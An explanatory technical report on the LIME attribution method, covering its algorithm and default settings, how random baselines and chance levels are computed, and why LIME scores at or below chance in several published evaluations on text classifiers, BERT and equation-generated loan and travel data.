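# When LIME explanations score worse than random ones, and what that says about local surrogate explanations

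## How LIME works and what it means to score worse than random

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Suppose a bank's model puts a loan applicant's chance of repaying at 90 percent. LIME returns a short list of the applicant's features with a number beside each one, such as income +0.47 and debt +0.17, and users take a larger number to mean a more important feature. Such a list is called an attribution. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to help people decide whether to trust a classifier, and it has since become one of the most widely used tools of its kind.

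In the terms set out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025), LIME is local (it explains one prediction, not the whole model), model-agnostic (it needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any model) and post-hoc (it is a separate procedure applied after training). LIME fits a local surrogate, a much simpler model that imitates the model being explained, called the black-box model, near one input. The surrogate's coefficients serve as the explanation. Mumuni and Mumuni warn that post-hoc explanations in general may not reflect what a prediction was actually based on.

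Researchers test attributions by comparing them with a reference attribution, a set of importance values or a ranking that they consider correct. A careful test also scores random attributions. LIME easily beats the random attributions in some of these tests, does no better in others, and does worse in a few. Scoring worse is surprising for a method that queries the model thousands of times to produce an explanation. How surprising it is depends on what LIME computes and what score random attributions would get.

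### From one table row to a list of coefficients

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the official software, under default settings, processes one row of a table, such as a loan applicant, with d numeric features. The software first cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the training rows. It then goes through five steps.

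1. It draws altered copies of the row. For every feature of every copy it picks a bin at random, then draws a value inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution with the mean and spread of the training data there. It also notes a 1 for each feature that landed in the same bin as the original row, and a 0 for each feature that landed elsewhere.
2. It feeds the altered values to the black-box model and stores the outputs.
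3. It gives each copy a weight, which shrinks as the number of features in a different bin grows.
4. It fits a linear model that predicts the stored outputs from the ones and zeros, with the heavier copies counting for more.
5. It reports the largest coefficients of that linear model.

The fit in step 4 minimises a weighted sum of squared errors plus a penalty:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2$$

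Here n is the number of altered copies, x_i is the i-th copy and f(x_i) is the black-box model's output for it. For a classifier, f is the probability of one class. The value z_ij is 1 if copy i has feature j in the row's own bin and 0 if not. The intercept β_0 is the surrogate's prediction for a copy that shares no bin with the row, and β_j is the coefficient that LIME reports as the importance of feature j. The constant λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients toward zero. The weight is

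$$\pi_i = \exp\!\Big(\frac{-D_i^2}{2\nu^2}\Big)$$

where D_i is the distance between copy i and the original row, and ν is the kernel width, the setting that decides how fast a copy loses weight as it gets farther away. With binned features, D_i² is simply the number of features in which the two bins differ.

In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation more generally, as the simple model that minimises the sum of an unfaithfulness term and a complexity term. That model could be a small decision tree or a list of rules, but in practice they use linear models with at most K non-zero coefficients. They choose the K features with Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit those K by least squares. By default, the software selects features differently. If the user asks for six features or fewer, it adds them one at a time, keeping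 whichever improves the fit most. If the user asks for more, it fits all features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. In both cases it ends with a ridge fit. The LIME algorithms in the paper and the package therefore differ slightly, and it matters which one a test used.

A small example with two features shows the arithmetic. The applicant's income and debt each fall in some quartile. A random copy matches the row's bin on a given feature one time in four, so of every 16 copies, on average, one matches on both features, three match on income only, three on debt only, and nine on neither. Suppose the black-box model's output depends only on which bins match:

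| Copy matches the row on | Copies per 16 | Weight at the default width | Model output |
|---|---|---|---|
| income and debt | 1 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| income only | 3 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| debt only | 3 | 0.64 | 0.3 |
| neither | 9 | 0.41 | 0.2 |

If all copies had equal weight, there would be a shortcut. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for a very large kernel width, many copies and four bins, each coefficient approaches 4/3 times a difference: the average output over copies that match on that feature, minus the average output over all copies. The average over all 16 copies is 0.3375. Over the copies that match on income it is 0.675, which gives income a coefficient of 4/3 × 0.3375 = 0.45. Over those that match on debt it is 0.45, and the coefficient for debt is 0.15. With the default weights the same fit gives 0.47 and 0.17, the numbers in the opening example. (These figures leave out the ridge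 penalty, which hardly matters with thousands of copies.)

The surrogate's prediction for the applicant is then about 0.81, although the black-box model's output is 0.9. The two differ because income and debt reinforce each other in this model, and a simple sum can't represent that interaction. The overall fit is still good, with a weighted R² of about 0.96. The software returns this R² with the coefficients, so a user can at least notice when the linear approximation is poor. Ribeiro and colleagues conceded from the start that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

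The coefficient of 0.47 compares "income in this applicant's quartile" with "income in one of the other three quartiles", so it is not a slope. Suppose a model just adds up its features, each spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a feature has slope 1 and the row sits in the top quartile, where the average is 87.5, the coefficient is 87.5 minus the average of the other three quartiles, 37.5, which makes 50. If another feature has slope 2 and the row sits in the third quartile, the coefficient is 2 × (62.5 − 45.8), or about 33. LIME ranks the first feature higher, while a reference attribution built from slopes would rank the second higher. Both rankings are correct for what they measure, but a test that compares them will count the difference as an error by LIME.

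### The default settings for tables, text and images

Most published tests run LIME with its default settings, so their results depend heavily on those defaults. The LIME documentation lists most of these settings.

| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| How a copy differs | new bin and value for each feature | some words deleted | some segments painted over |
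| Inputs to the surrogate | same bin or not | word present or not | segment present or not |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| Kernel width (d = number of features) | 0.75 × √d | 25, with distances multiplied by 100 | 0.25 |
| Weight of a copy with half its features changed | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight of a copy with all features changed | 0.41 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Features reported | 10 | 10 | all; the standard display shows the top 5 positive ones |

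The two rows of weights follow from the kernel formula and the default widths. For tables, they are the same for any number of features because the width grows with √d. The default kernel for tables discounts distant copies only mildly, since a copy that shares no bins with the row still counts 41 percent as much as one that shares every bin. Changing the width can change the explanation, sometimes badly. The literature also uses two other conventions. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as √(0.75d), whereas the documentation and the code both have 0.75 × √d. The kernel in the 2016 paper has no factor 2 in the denominator, so the same width gives a narrower kernel there than in the software.

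The location of the copies matters as much as their weights. For numeric columns, the documentation describes draws from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data, or optionally on the row, but this applies only if the user turns binning off. With the default binning, the code for tables, of which *lime tabular* is a public copy, draws bins for every column at the frequencies they have in the training data, and the option to centre on the row has no effect. The copies therefore spread over the whole range of the training data by default, and the explanation is local only because of the row's bins and the weights. The software also draws each feature independently of the others. If income and debt rise together in the real data, the copies will still include many people with high income and no debt.

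For text, the features are the distinct words of the document. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) explains that, for each copy, the software picks a number between 1 and the number of distinct words, chooses that many words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. Since any number of deletions is equally likely, the copies range from nearly the full document to nothing. The weight depends only on the share of words deleted. The width of 25 for text is equivalent to the 0.25 for images, because the code multiplies the cosine distance by 100 for text. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose this width, and they do not find the default satisfactory.

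Images need one more step, because single pixels mean little to a person. The software first uses an algorithm called quickshift to group the pixels into segments, which are contiguous patches of similar colour. To make each altered copy of the image, it then flips a fair coin for each segment to decide whether to leave it unchanged or fill it with its own average colour (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). About half the picture is therefore replaced in a typical copy. A segment that is already close to one flat colour barely changes when it is filled, so its coefficient can come out near zero even if the black-box model depends on it.

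All three cases use a ridge penalty λ of 1, which is tiny compared with a sum over thousands of copies. The copies are random in each case, so two runs on the same input can give somewhat different coefficients.

### Three methods for comparison

Tests of LIME usually run a few other attribution methods beside it. Three of them come up again and again.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It treats the features as players and credits each one with the average change in the model's output when it joins the features already present, taken over all orders of joining. The user has to decide what the output is when a feature is absent. The two usual answers are to fill in reference values or to average over data consistent with the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note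 that these agree only if the features are independent.

Plain gradients are the simplest attribution method. A feature's attribution is the derivative of the model's output with respect to that feature at the given input, which measures the effect of a very small change in the feature. Unlike LIME, this method requires a differentiable model and usually access to the model's internals.

Integrated gradients averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by how much that feature changed. The resulting numbers add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs.

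The three are more closely related to LIME than they look. Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP, solves a weighted least-squares problem very much like LIME's, but with different weights and no bins. For smooth image models, Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME's coefficient for a segment resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels. Explanations can still disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. One method's output is therefore a poor substitute for the right answer when judging another method.

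### Random baselines and chance levels

A method's score means little unless we know how well random guessing does. The random baseline is an attribution drawn at random and scored by the same test as the method. Its average score is the chance level, which takes only a line or two to derive for the common scores.

Suppose the test counts a success only if the method ranks all n features in exactly the reference order. A random ranking is equally likely to be any of the n! possible orders, so the chance level is 1/n!. That is 1 in 6 for three features, 1 in 120 for five, and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten.

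One measure is the share of the k most important features in the reference attribution that the method also puts in its top k. A random choice of k features out of d includes any given feature with probability k/d, so the expected share is also k/d. This is 25 percent with 20 features and k = 5, and 50 percent with 8 features and k = 4. In the second case, a method that finds half of the important features does no better than chance. In text tests, the chance level varies with document length, so a fair comparison has to average it over the same documents used to score the method.

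*Rank correlation* runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. A random ranking is as likely as its reversal, and the two have opposite correlations, so random rankings average 0, but individual scores vary widely. For Spearman's correlation, the usual version, their standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1) for n features, which is 0.5 for five features.

*ROC-AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits references that only mark features as important or unimportant. It is the probability that a randomly picked important feature gets a higher value than a randomly picked unimportant one. Random values score 0.5 on average, because either feature is equally likely to get the higher value.

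Some tests have no formula for the score a random ranking would get. If a test deletes the top-ranked features and measures how much the model's output changes, that score depends on the model and the data, so the experimenter has to run random rankings through the test to find it.

A method is at chance if its score is indistinguishable from the random baseline's, and below chance if it scores reliably worse. People often confuse the two, which is especially easy with exact-order scores. If LIME never reproduces the reference order in a test with five features and 100 rows, it may still be at chance, because random rankings would average only 0.83 matches and would score zero in 43 percent of such tests. It would take about 360 rows without a match to make guessing an unlikely explanation at the usual 5 percent level.

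Even then the ranking need not be backwards, or even bad. Suppose a method gets five features right every time except that it swaps the first two:

| Score, five features | Top two swapped | Order fully reversed | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact order | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Top 1 found | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Share of top 2 found | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| ROC-AUC, top two count as important | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

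The swapped ranking does worse than chance on the first two scores, because it fails on every row and random guessing would sometimes succeed. It does extremely well on the other three. A low exact-order score alone therefore doesn't show whether a ranking is nearly correct or reversed.

A reliably negative correlation, or a ROC-AUC reliably under 0.5, is a much stronger finding, because noise alone does not ordinarily produce it. A ranking of pure noise scores at chance on average, and adding noise to a good ranking only lowers its score toward chance. An attribution that reliably scores below chance must be related to the reference in the wrong direction, so it still contains information. For example, reversing a ranking with a ROC-AUC of 0.3 raises its score to 0.7. This suggests a systematic mismatch in LIME, in the reference or in the scoring. One simple possibility is that the test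 treats the sign of the coefficients differently from LIME. LIME's software sorts coefficients by absolute value, so a feature that pushes strongly against the predicted class ranks near the top. If a test sorts the same coefficients from most positive to most negative, that feature drops to the bottom.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The mismatch can also lie in what the test treats as correct. An attribution is faithful if it agrees with what the black-box model responds to, and plausible if it agrees with what people consider important. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed for faithfulness. They required "local fidelity", meaning that an explanation must correspond to how the model behaves near the input.

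One of their own examples shows the two coming apart. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94 percent of held-out posts right. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words behind the prediction. These come from the headers of the messages and have nothing to do with either subject. As a description of what atheists write about, the list is absurd. As a description of the classifier, it is probably right. "Posting" appears in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those are in the atheism class, so a classifier that picks up the word gains a lot of accuracy from it. (The word counts matter here, because without them the only evidence that the classifier uses the headers would be LIME's own output.)

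Suppose someone tests explanations by asking people to mark the words that reveal what a post is about, then measuring what share of those words each explanation's top five includes. In a post of 50 distinct words, people mark five, none from the header. If the classifier relies mainly on header words, a perfectly faithful top five could include none of the marked words and score 0 percent, while five words picked at random would score 10 percent on average.

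## Text classifiers: above random in 2016, below chance in 2026

The first evidence that LIME beats random attributions came from text classifiers. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose important words they already knew, and it found more than 90 percent of those words. In a 2026 test with a different kind of classifier and a different reference attribution, LIME scored at chance on one dataset and far below chance on two others. The two tests differ so much that comparing their results alone explains little about why LIME did worse in the second. Details of each test, and a third test from 2020, narrow down the possible reasons.

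### Classifiers that use at most ten words

Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They used 1,600 of each for training and kept the other 400 for testing. They chose two kinds of classifier that a person can read directly. A sparse logistic regression adds up a weight for each word, with most weights at zero. A decision tree checks whether particular words are present, one at a time. They restricted both so that at most ten words could affect any one prediction, and those words served as the reference attribution.

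Each explanation method then picked ten words per review. Its score was recall, the share of the words used by the classifier that were among those ten. LIME used 15,000 altered copies of each review, three times the current default, and settings chosen by cross-validation. Its average recall was above 90 percent for both classifiers on both datasets.

The random baseline picked ten words at random, so its expected recall is 20 percent in a review with 50 distinct words and 10 percent in one with 100. It could match LIME only if the reviews had about 11 distinct words each, so LIME clearly beat chance. But recall is a generous score because it ignores the order of the ten words and doesn't penalize irrelevant ones. If a classifier uses only four words in a review, LIME can list those four plus six irrelevant ones and still get 100 percent recall.

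The comparison also included two other methods. The greedy method removes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction changes or it has removed ten words. The Parzen method approximates the classifier with a smooth function and selects the words with the largest gradients. Greedy and Parzen did about equally well on logistic regression, but greedy was much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's prediction.

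Suppose a tree classifies a review as positive if it contains "superb" or "moving", and the review contains both. Deleting either word alone leaves the output at 1, so the greedy method finds neither. LIME makes copies of the review with many words deleted at once, and the copies that lack both words get an output of 0. If LIME kept each word with probability one half, the output would average 1 over copies with "superb" and 0.5 over copies without it. Both "superb" and "moving" would therefore get a coefficient of 0.5.

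Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that LIME for text gives meaningful explanations of linear models and decision trees. The 2016 test used nearly the same two model types (logistic regression is a linear model passed through an S-shaped curve), so LIME's success there is what their proof would lead us to expect.

Ribeiro and colleagues needed another way to test explanations of classifiers that nobody can read directly, so they declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and counted a prediction as trustworthy if it stayed the same after they deleted those words. A simulated user then tried to identify the trustworthy predictions from the explanations alone. The table gives the range of F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall, out of 100) across both datasets and four classifiers: logistic regression, nearest neighbours, a support vector machine, and a random forest of 1,000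 trees using averaged word vectors.

| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| LIME | 92–97 |
| Parzen | 82–94 |
| Greedy | 45–58 |
| Random words | 14–15 |

LIME did well even on the forest, but its lead over random words exaggerates how good its chosen words were. With LIME, the simulated user subtracted the untrustworthy words from the surrogate and checked whether the surrogate's prediction changed. With random words, the user rejected a prediction if even one untrustworthy word was on the list. A list of ten random words has only about a 6 percent chance (0.75 to the tenth power) of containing no untrustworthy words, so this user rejected nearly every prediction. The reference also favors LIME because it depends on what happens when words are removed, which is what LIME's surrogate is trained to predict.

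### Planting the words to be found

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, objected that results on readable classifiers may not carry over to the black-box models that people need explained. So they planted the answer in the training data. They picked two words at random, found all training reviews that contained both, and gave those reviews the same label, whichever was rarer among them. A classifier trained on the altered data learns that this pair of words decides the label.

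They checked that each classifier followed the planted rule on at least 90 percent of the affected reviews. Then they explained test reviews whose label the rule had flipped, and counted how many of the two planted words appeared in each method's top one to five words. The reviews covered films from IMDb, phones from Amazon and books from Goodreads. For each combination of dataset and classifier type, they tested five random word pairs, with 50 reviews per pair.

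On most of the black-box models (random forests, boosted trees and small neural networks), a greedy method ranked first or close to first, ahead of LIME and SHAP. On decision trees the order was reversed, as in 2016. On logistic regression the methods did not differ significantly.

Sippy and colleagues found this surprising because the planted rule is an interaction between two words, and the greedy method ignores interactions. The result is less surprising given that the rule applies only if both words are present, so deleting either one switches it off. This is the easiest case for deleting words one at a time, and the opposite of the "superb" or "moving" example. The form of the rule can't fully explain the result, though, because the greedy method did poorly on decision trees with the same kind of rule.

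Losing to a greedy method is also very different from losing to a random one. Five words picked at random from a review with 100 distinct words would include 5 percent of the planted words on average, which is an easy score to beat. Sippy and colleagues ran no random baseline and warned against treating their scores as absolute. If a planted word usually occurs with another word, the classifier may learn to rely on that other word instead, and a method that correctly reports this loses points. On average this hurts every method equally, so comparisons between methods remain fair.

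### BERT and words marked by people

All the classifiers so far ignored word order. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, tested LIME on BERT, a neural network pre-trained on large amounts of text, which reads each word in the context of its sentence. They fine-tuned it for three tasks:

- SST-2 consists of sentences from film reviews, which the classifier labels positive or negative.
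- HateXplain consists of social media posts, which it labels hateful, offensive or normal. The test left out the normal ones.
- CoLA consists of sentences that are acceptable English or not. The test used only unacceptable ones.

The 2026 test covered explanations of 50 texts from each dataset, all of which BERT had classified correctly. The reference was the words that people had marked as the reason for the label, because nobody knows which words BERT uses. In the terms of the previous section, this test measured plausibility, whereas the 2016 test measured faithfulness.

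The marks vary in quality. On Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the annotators reached 0.84 on SST-2, 0.64 on CoLA and only 0.46 on HateXplain. For SST-2 and CoLA, two people labelled the test sentences independently, according to the paper's main text, but according to an appendix they checked words that a language model had proposed.

Mihaila and colleagues scored each ranking by ROC-AUC. They did not test random words, as some studies of attention and gradients do, but the chance level for ROC-AUC is 0.5. The row for the reversed ranking is not in their paper and is calculated as 1 minus LIME's score.

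| ROC-AUC | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LIME, ranking reversed | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.745 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Chance level | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

LIME-LLM, the new method the paper proposes, has the best published score on all three datasets. Mihaila and colleagues describe it as 34 percent better than LIME on SST-2, 87 percent better on HateXplain and 135 percent better on CoLA. The last figure is large mainly because LIME's score is so low. On CoLA, LIME-LLM is about 0.1 above chance, while LIME is about 0.25 below it. Reversing LIME's ranking would score higher than LIME-LLM on both HateXplain and CoLA.

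### Broken sentences and fluent replacements

Mihaila and colleagues attribute the below-chance scores to the altered copies LIME makes of each text. LIME deletes random words, so "The movie was bad" may become "movie bad". To a classifier that only counts words, this is a shorter review. BERT was trained on natural sentences, so its output on a fragment may have little to do with how it classifies the original.

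LIME relies heavily on fragments made by deleting words from the original sentence. For a sentence of 20 different words, copies missing at least five of them carry about 60 percent of the total weight under the default text settings. This is a particular problem on CoLA, where the classifier labels sentences as acceptable English or not, because deleting words at random damages the grammar of almost any sentence.

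LIME-LLM replaces words instead of deleting them. For each text it goes through the following steps:

1. It chooses which words to keep and which to mask.
2. It asks a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main test, to fill the gaps while leaving the kept words exactly as they are. In ten of the 20 copies the new words should preserve the predicted label. In the other ten they should push the text toward a different label, and the prompt forbids synonyms for the important words that it masked.
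3. It runs the black-box model on the 20 new texts.
4. It weights each copy by its similarity to the original, averaging a measure of shared words and a measure of similar meaning.
5. It fits a linear surrogate to the pattern of kept and replaced words.

With "bad" masked, a copy might read "The movie was great". The coefficient of "bad" then measures the word's effect compared with some other word that fits, rather than with a gap as in LIME.

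LLiMe also uses a language model to write the copies, but it paraphrases more freely. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) report that the method gives richer and more easily interpreted explanations than standard LIME. Mihaila and colleagues argue that free paraphrasing changes wording, syntax and tone at once, so the surrogate can't separate their effects. In their test, LLiMe scored below 0.5 on all three datasets and did worse than LIME on SST-2. On HateXplain it produced no valid explanation for 86 percent of the posts, possibly because the language model refused to paraphrase toxic text. That leaves about seven posts, too few for its score of 0.480 to be reliable. The scores on the other two datasets are more informative, and they show that fluent copies are not enough for a good ranking.

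The results also don't show that fluency is what makes LIME-LLM better. It differs from LIME in several ways, and one of them could raise its score without making it more faithful. When it writes copies meant to change the label, it tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Those words are then missing from the copies where the output changes, so the surrogate gives them large coefficients. BERT's output still has to change for this to happen, but the choice of words to test depends partly on a language model's prediction of which words matter, and that prediction is likely to resemble the words people mark. A version of LIME that deletes words using the same masks would separate the effect of fluency from the effect of word choice, but Mihaila and colleagues didn't test one.

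LIME-LLM scored higher than LIME with all three language models tested, and with Gemini 3 Flash it reached 0.659 on HateXplain. The paper's claim that averaging the two similarity measures used for weighting "consistently improves fidelity" does not match its own results. Weighting by shared words alone scored higher than the average on CoLA (0.622 against 0.598), and weighting by similar meaning alone scored higher on SST-2 (0.697 against 0.681).

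The bigger difficulty for the deletion argument is how far below chance LIME scored. Mihaila and colleagues write that on CoLA, broken samples "provide no signal". If a lack of signal were the only problem, LIME's coefficients would be noise and would score about 0.5. SHAP, which by their description also deletes words, scored between 0.52 and 0.55 on the three datasets. Broken sentences could well explain SHAP's scores, but for LIME to score 0.255, something must also be reversing its ranking.

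### What could turn a ranking around

Bad luck probably doesn't explain the two low scores, even with only 50 texts. The ROC-AUC of one text lies between 0 and 1, so under random guessing its standard deviation is at most 0.5, and that of the average over 50 texts is at most 0.071. The CoLA score is 3.5 of these maximum standard deviations below chance, and the HateXplain score is 2.3 below. The standard deviation would only be this large if every text had just one marked and one unmarked word. With more words it is smaller, which puts both scores even more standard deviations below chance.

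Sample size matters more for the scores near 0.5. SST-2 has three marked words per sentence on average. If each sentence has 18 words, random rankings of 50 such sentences would usually average between 0.45 and 0.55, and the LIME and SHAP scores both fall in that range. The paper's intervals of about ±0.003 for LIME don't capture this uncertainty because they come from 30 repeated runs on the same texts. They only rule out LIME's own sampling noise as the cause.

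The reference here is the set of words that people marked as important, and BERT may respond to other words. This could easily explain why no method came near the 90 percent of 2016, although that figure was recall and the newer scores are ROC-AUC. Disagreement among annotators further lowers the highest achievable score. But a faithful method would score below 0.5 only if BERT responded more to the unmarked words than to the marked ones. Integrated gradients scored 0.579 on HateXplain for the same classifier, which is some evidence against that. The evidence is weaker on CoLA, where it scored only 0.540. People may mark the place where a sentence goes wrong while BERT reacts to something else.

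The lower scores may come from the change of model, since BERT is much more complex than the 2016 classifiers and a linear surrogate may fit it badly. No one tested BERT against a known set of words, or the simple classifiers against human marks, so these results can't isolate the model's effect. A poor fit would normally weaken a ranking, but there is no obvious reason it would reverse one.

Scoring explanations for the wrong class or with the wrong sign is a simple mistake that would produce all three of LIME's results. For text, LIME's software explains class 1 unless the user asks for another. Class 1 is usually "positive" in SST-2, "normal" in HateXplain and "acceptable" in CoLA. Mihaila and colleagues ran the official software with its default parameters, and their test had no normal posts and no acceptable sentences.

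Suppose they scored the signed coefficients for class 1. A slur makes "normal" less likely, so it gets a strongly negative coefficient and ranks at the bottom, even though people marked it. Every ranking for HateXplain and CoLA would then be reversed. On SST-2, where half the sentences are positive and half negative, the good rankings and the reversed ones would roughly cancel out. This would produce two scores well below 0.5 and one close to 0.5, as in the table.

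This is a conjecture, since Mihaila and colleagues don't report which class they scored or whether they used signed or absolute coefficients. If they used absolute values, the choice of class would make no difference on the two-class datasets, because the coefficients for one class are the negatives of those for the other. The CoLA score would then mean that unmarked words had larger effects than marked ones. That could happen if deleting an essential verb changes BERT's output more than deleting the word that made the sentence unacceptable. This explanation fits HateXplain less well, because deleting a slur should have a large effect.

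Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. This may be a slip in the write-up. If they did run LIME with a width of 0.75, a copy of a 20-word sentence with one word missing would get a weight of 0.003, and a copy with two words missing would get almost none. LIME would then amount to deleting one word at a time, and copies with many words missing could not have caused its low scores.

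Splitting the existing SST-2 results by label would test the conjecture about classes without generating new LIME explanations. If the scoring used class 1 throughout, LIME should score well above 0.5 on positive sentences and about as far below 0.5 on negative ones. If broken text is the problem, LIME should score close to 0.5 on both.

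## Loan and travel data: LIME's feature order against a known formula

Words that people mark are a weak reference because nobody knows whether a classifier uses them. Data generated from an equation seem to avoid this problem, since the equation determines every outcome. Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, built three such datasets, trained neural networks on them, and checked whether LIME's feature order matched a reference order. On a small loan dataset, it matched about as often as random guessing. On a much larger travel dataset, it matched far less often. But the reference order did not come directly from the equations, and several choices in the test could have produced these scores.

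### Three datasets built from equations

The Loan dataset has three features, each with four possible values:

- x₁ is employment: 2 for no job, 3 for a job held less than a year, 4 for one to three years, and 5 for longer.
- x₂ is the credit score, from 0 (below 580) to 3 (above 750).
- x₃ is the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments, from 0 (below 25 percent) to 3 (above 75 percent).

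An applicant's score is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 4 + 3x_2^3 + 8(x_1-2)^2 - x_3^4 & \text{with a job} \\ 12 + x_3^4 + 3x_2^3 & \text{without a job} \end{cases}$$

and the loan goes through if the score is at least 32. Someone with two years in a job, a credit score of 700 and debt payments of 30 percent gets 4 + 24 + 32 − 1 = 59. If debt payments rise to 80 percent, the score drops to −21. The second line looks like a misprint, because the plus sign means that debt helps people without a job. As printed, it would accept an unemployed applicant with the worst credit score as long as debt payments exceeded 75 percent of income. Amiri and colleagues removed ten of the 64 possible combinations as unrealistic, which may have included these.

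The two travel datasets start from formulas for household travel energy use. For Time, energy is travel time × speed × fuel economy. For Distance, it is trip frequency × trip distance ÷ vehicle occupancy × energy intensity. Both datasets also include the mode of travel as a feature. Amiri and colleagues made several variants of each formula, for example by squaring one variable or multiplying it by a constant. Each variant became a class, and the network had to predict which variant a row came from.

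| | Loan | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Classes | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Rows | 54 | 504,000 | 2,600,000 |
| Network accuracy | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| Rows explained | 54 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Altered copies per explanation | 25 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

They explained only rows that the network classified correctly and ran LIME 100 times. For Loan and Time, they also trained a second network with a different architecture. The explanations for the two networks did not differ significantly, so they used only one network for the remaining results.

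### A reference made with LIME's own regression

Amiri and colleagues built the reference order for each row from the real rows most similar to it, using the same number of rows as LIME had altered copies. They fitted a linear model to those rows with LIME's ridge regression and settings, then sorted the coefficients. The reference is therefore another local surrogate, fitted to real rows instead of altered copies. If the two orders disagree, the most likely reason is that the surrogates were fitted to different points, and the disagreement doesn't show which order is closer to the formula.

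The formula can give a different answer from both. Take an applicant with more than three years in a job and debt payments below 75 percent of income. The formula accepts this person at every credit score, but a linear model fitted to similar applicants could still give the credit score a large coefficient, because some of them have spent less time in their jobs or have more debt.

The reference also covers very different shares of the three datasets. On Loan, the 25 most similar rows are almost half the data. On Time, the 1,000 most similar rows are 0.2 percent of the data, while LIME's default copies spread over the whole range of every feature. A feature can have a strong effect over its whole range and almost none within a small neighbourhood, so the reference fit and LIME's fit could rank it differently without either being wrong.

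Another difficulty is that LIME explains the network, not the equation. Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that an explanation may score badly because of a fault in the model. Of the types of test Rahnama reviews, only those whose reference comes from a readable model, like the 2016 text test, avoid this "blame problem". Explaining only correct predictions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A network can classify all 54 loan applicants correctly and still give odd predictions for the altered copies LIME makes, which may have a fractional credit category such as 1.4.

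### The published scores beside chance

Amiri and colleagues counted how often LIME put the right feature second and how often it got the whole order right. They did not score random rankings, so the chance levels below are calculated for this report from the number of features, n, as 1/n for the second feature and 1/n! for the whole order.

| | Loan | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second feature correct, as published | 0.32 | 0.03 | 2.88 |
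| Chance | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Whole order correct, as published | 0.179 | 0.0008 | 0.08 |
| Chance | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.0083 |

The paper describes the values as percentages because they come from 100 runs, but the Loan figures look like proportions. The 2.88 can't be a proportion, so the table must contain either mixed units or a misprint. Three possible readings are shown below, all converted to percent, with the second-feature score followed by the whole-order score in each cell.

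| Reading | Loan | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Distance is in percent | 32 / 17.9 | 3 / 0.08 | 2.88 / 0.08 |
| All three are in percent | 0.32 / 0.179 | 0.03 / 0.0008 | 2.88 / 0.08 |
| All are proportions, and 2.88 should be 0.288 | 32 / 17.9 | 3 / 0.08 | 28.8 / 8 |
| Chance | 33.3 / 16.7 | 25 / 4.2 | 20 / 0.83 |

LIME scores far below chance on Time, whether the figure is a proportion or a percentage. A random order would match the reference on about 417 of the 10,000 rows. LIME matched it on about eight rows per run if the figure is a proportion, and on fewer than one if it is a percentage.

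The loan results are close to chance unless the figures are percentages. Percentages seem unlikely, because 0.32 and 0.179 would then be close to 1/3 and 1/6 only by coincidence.

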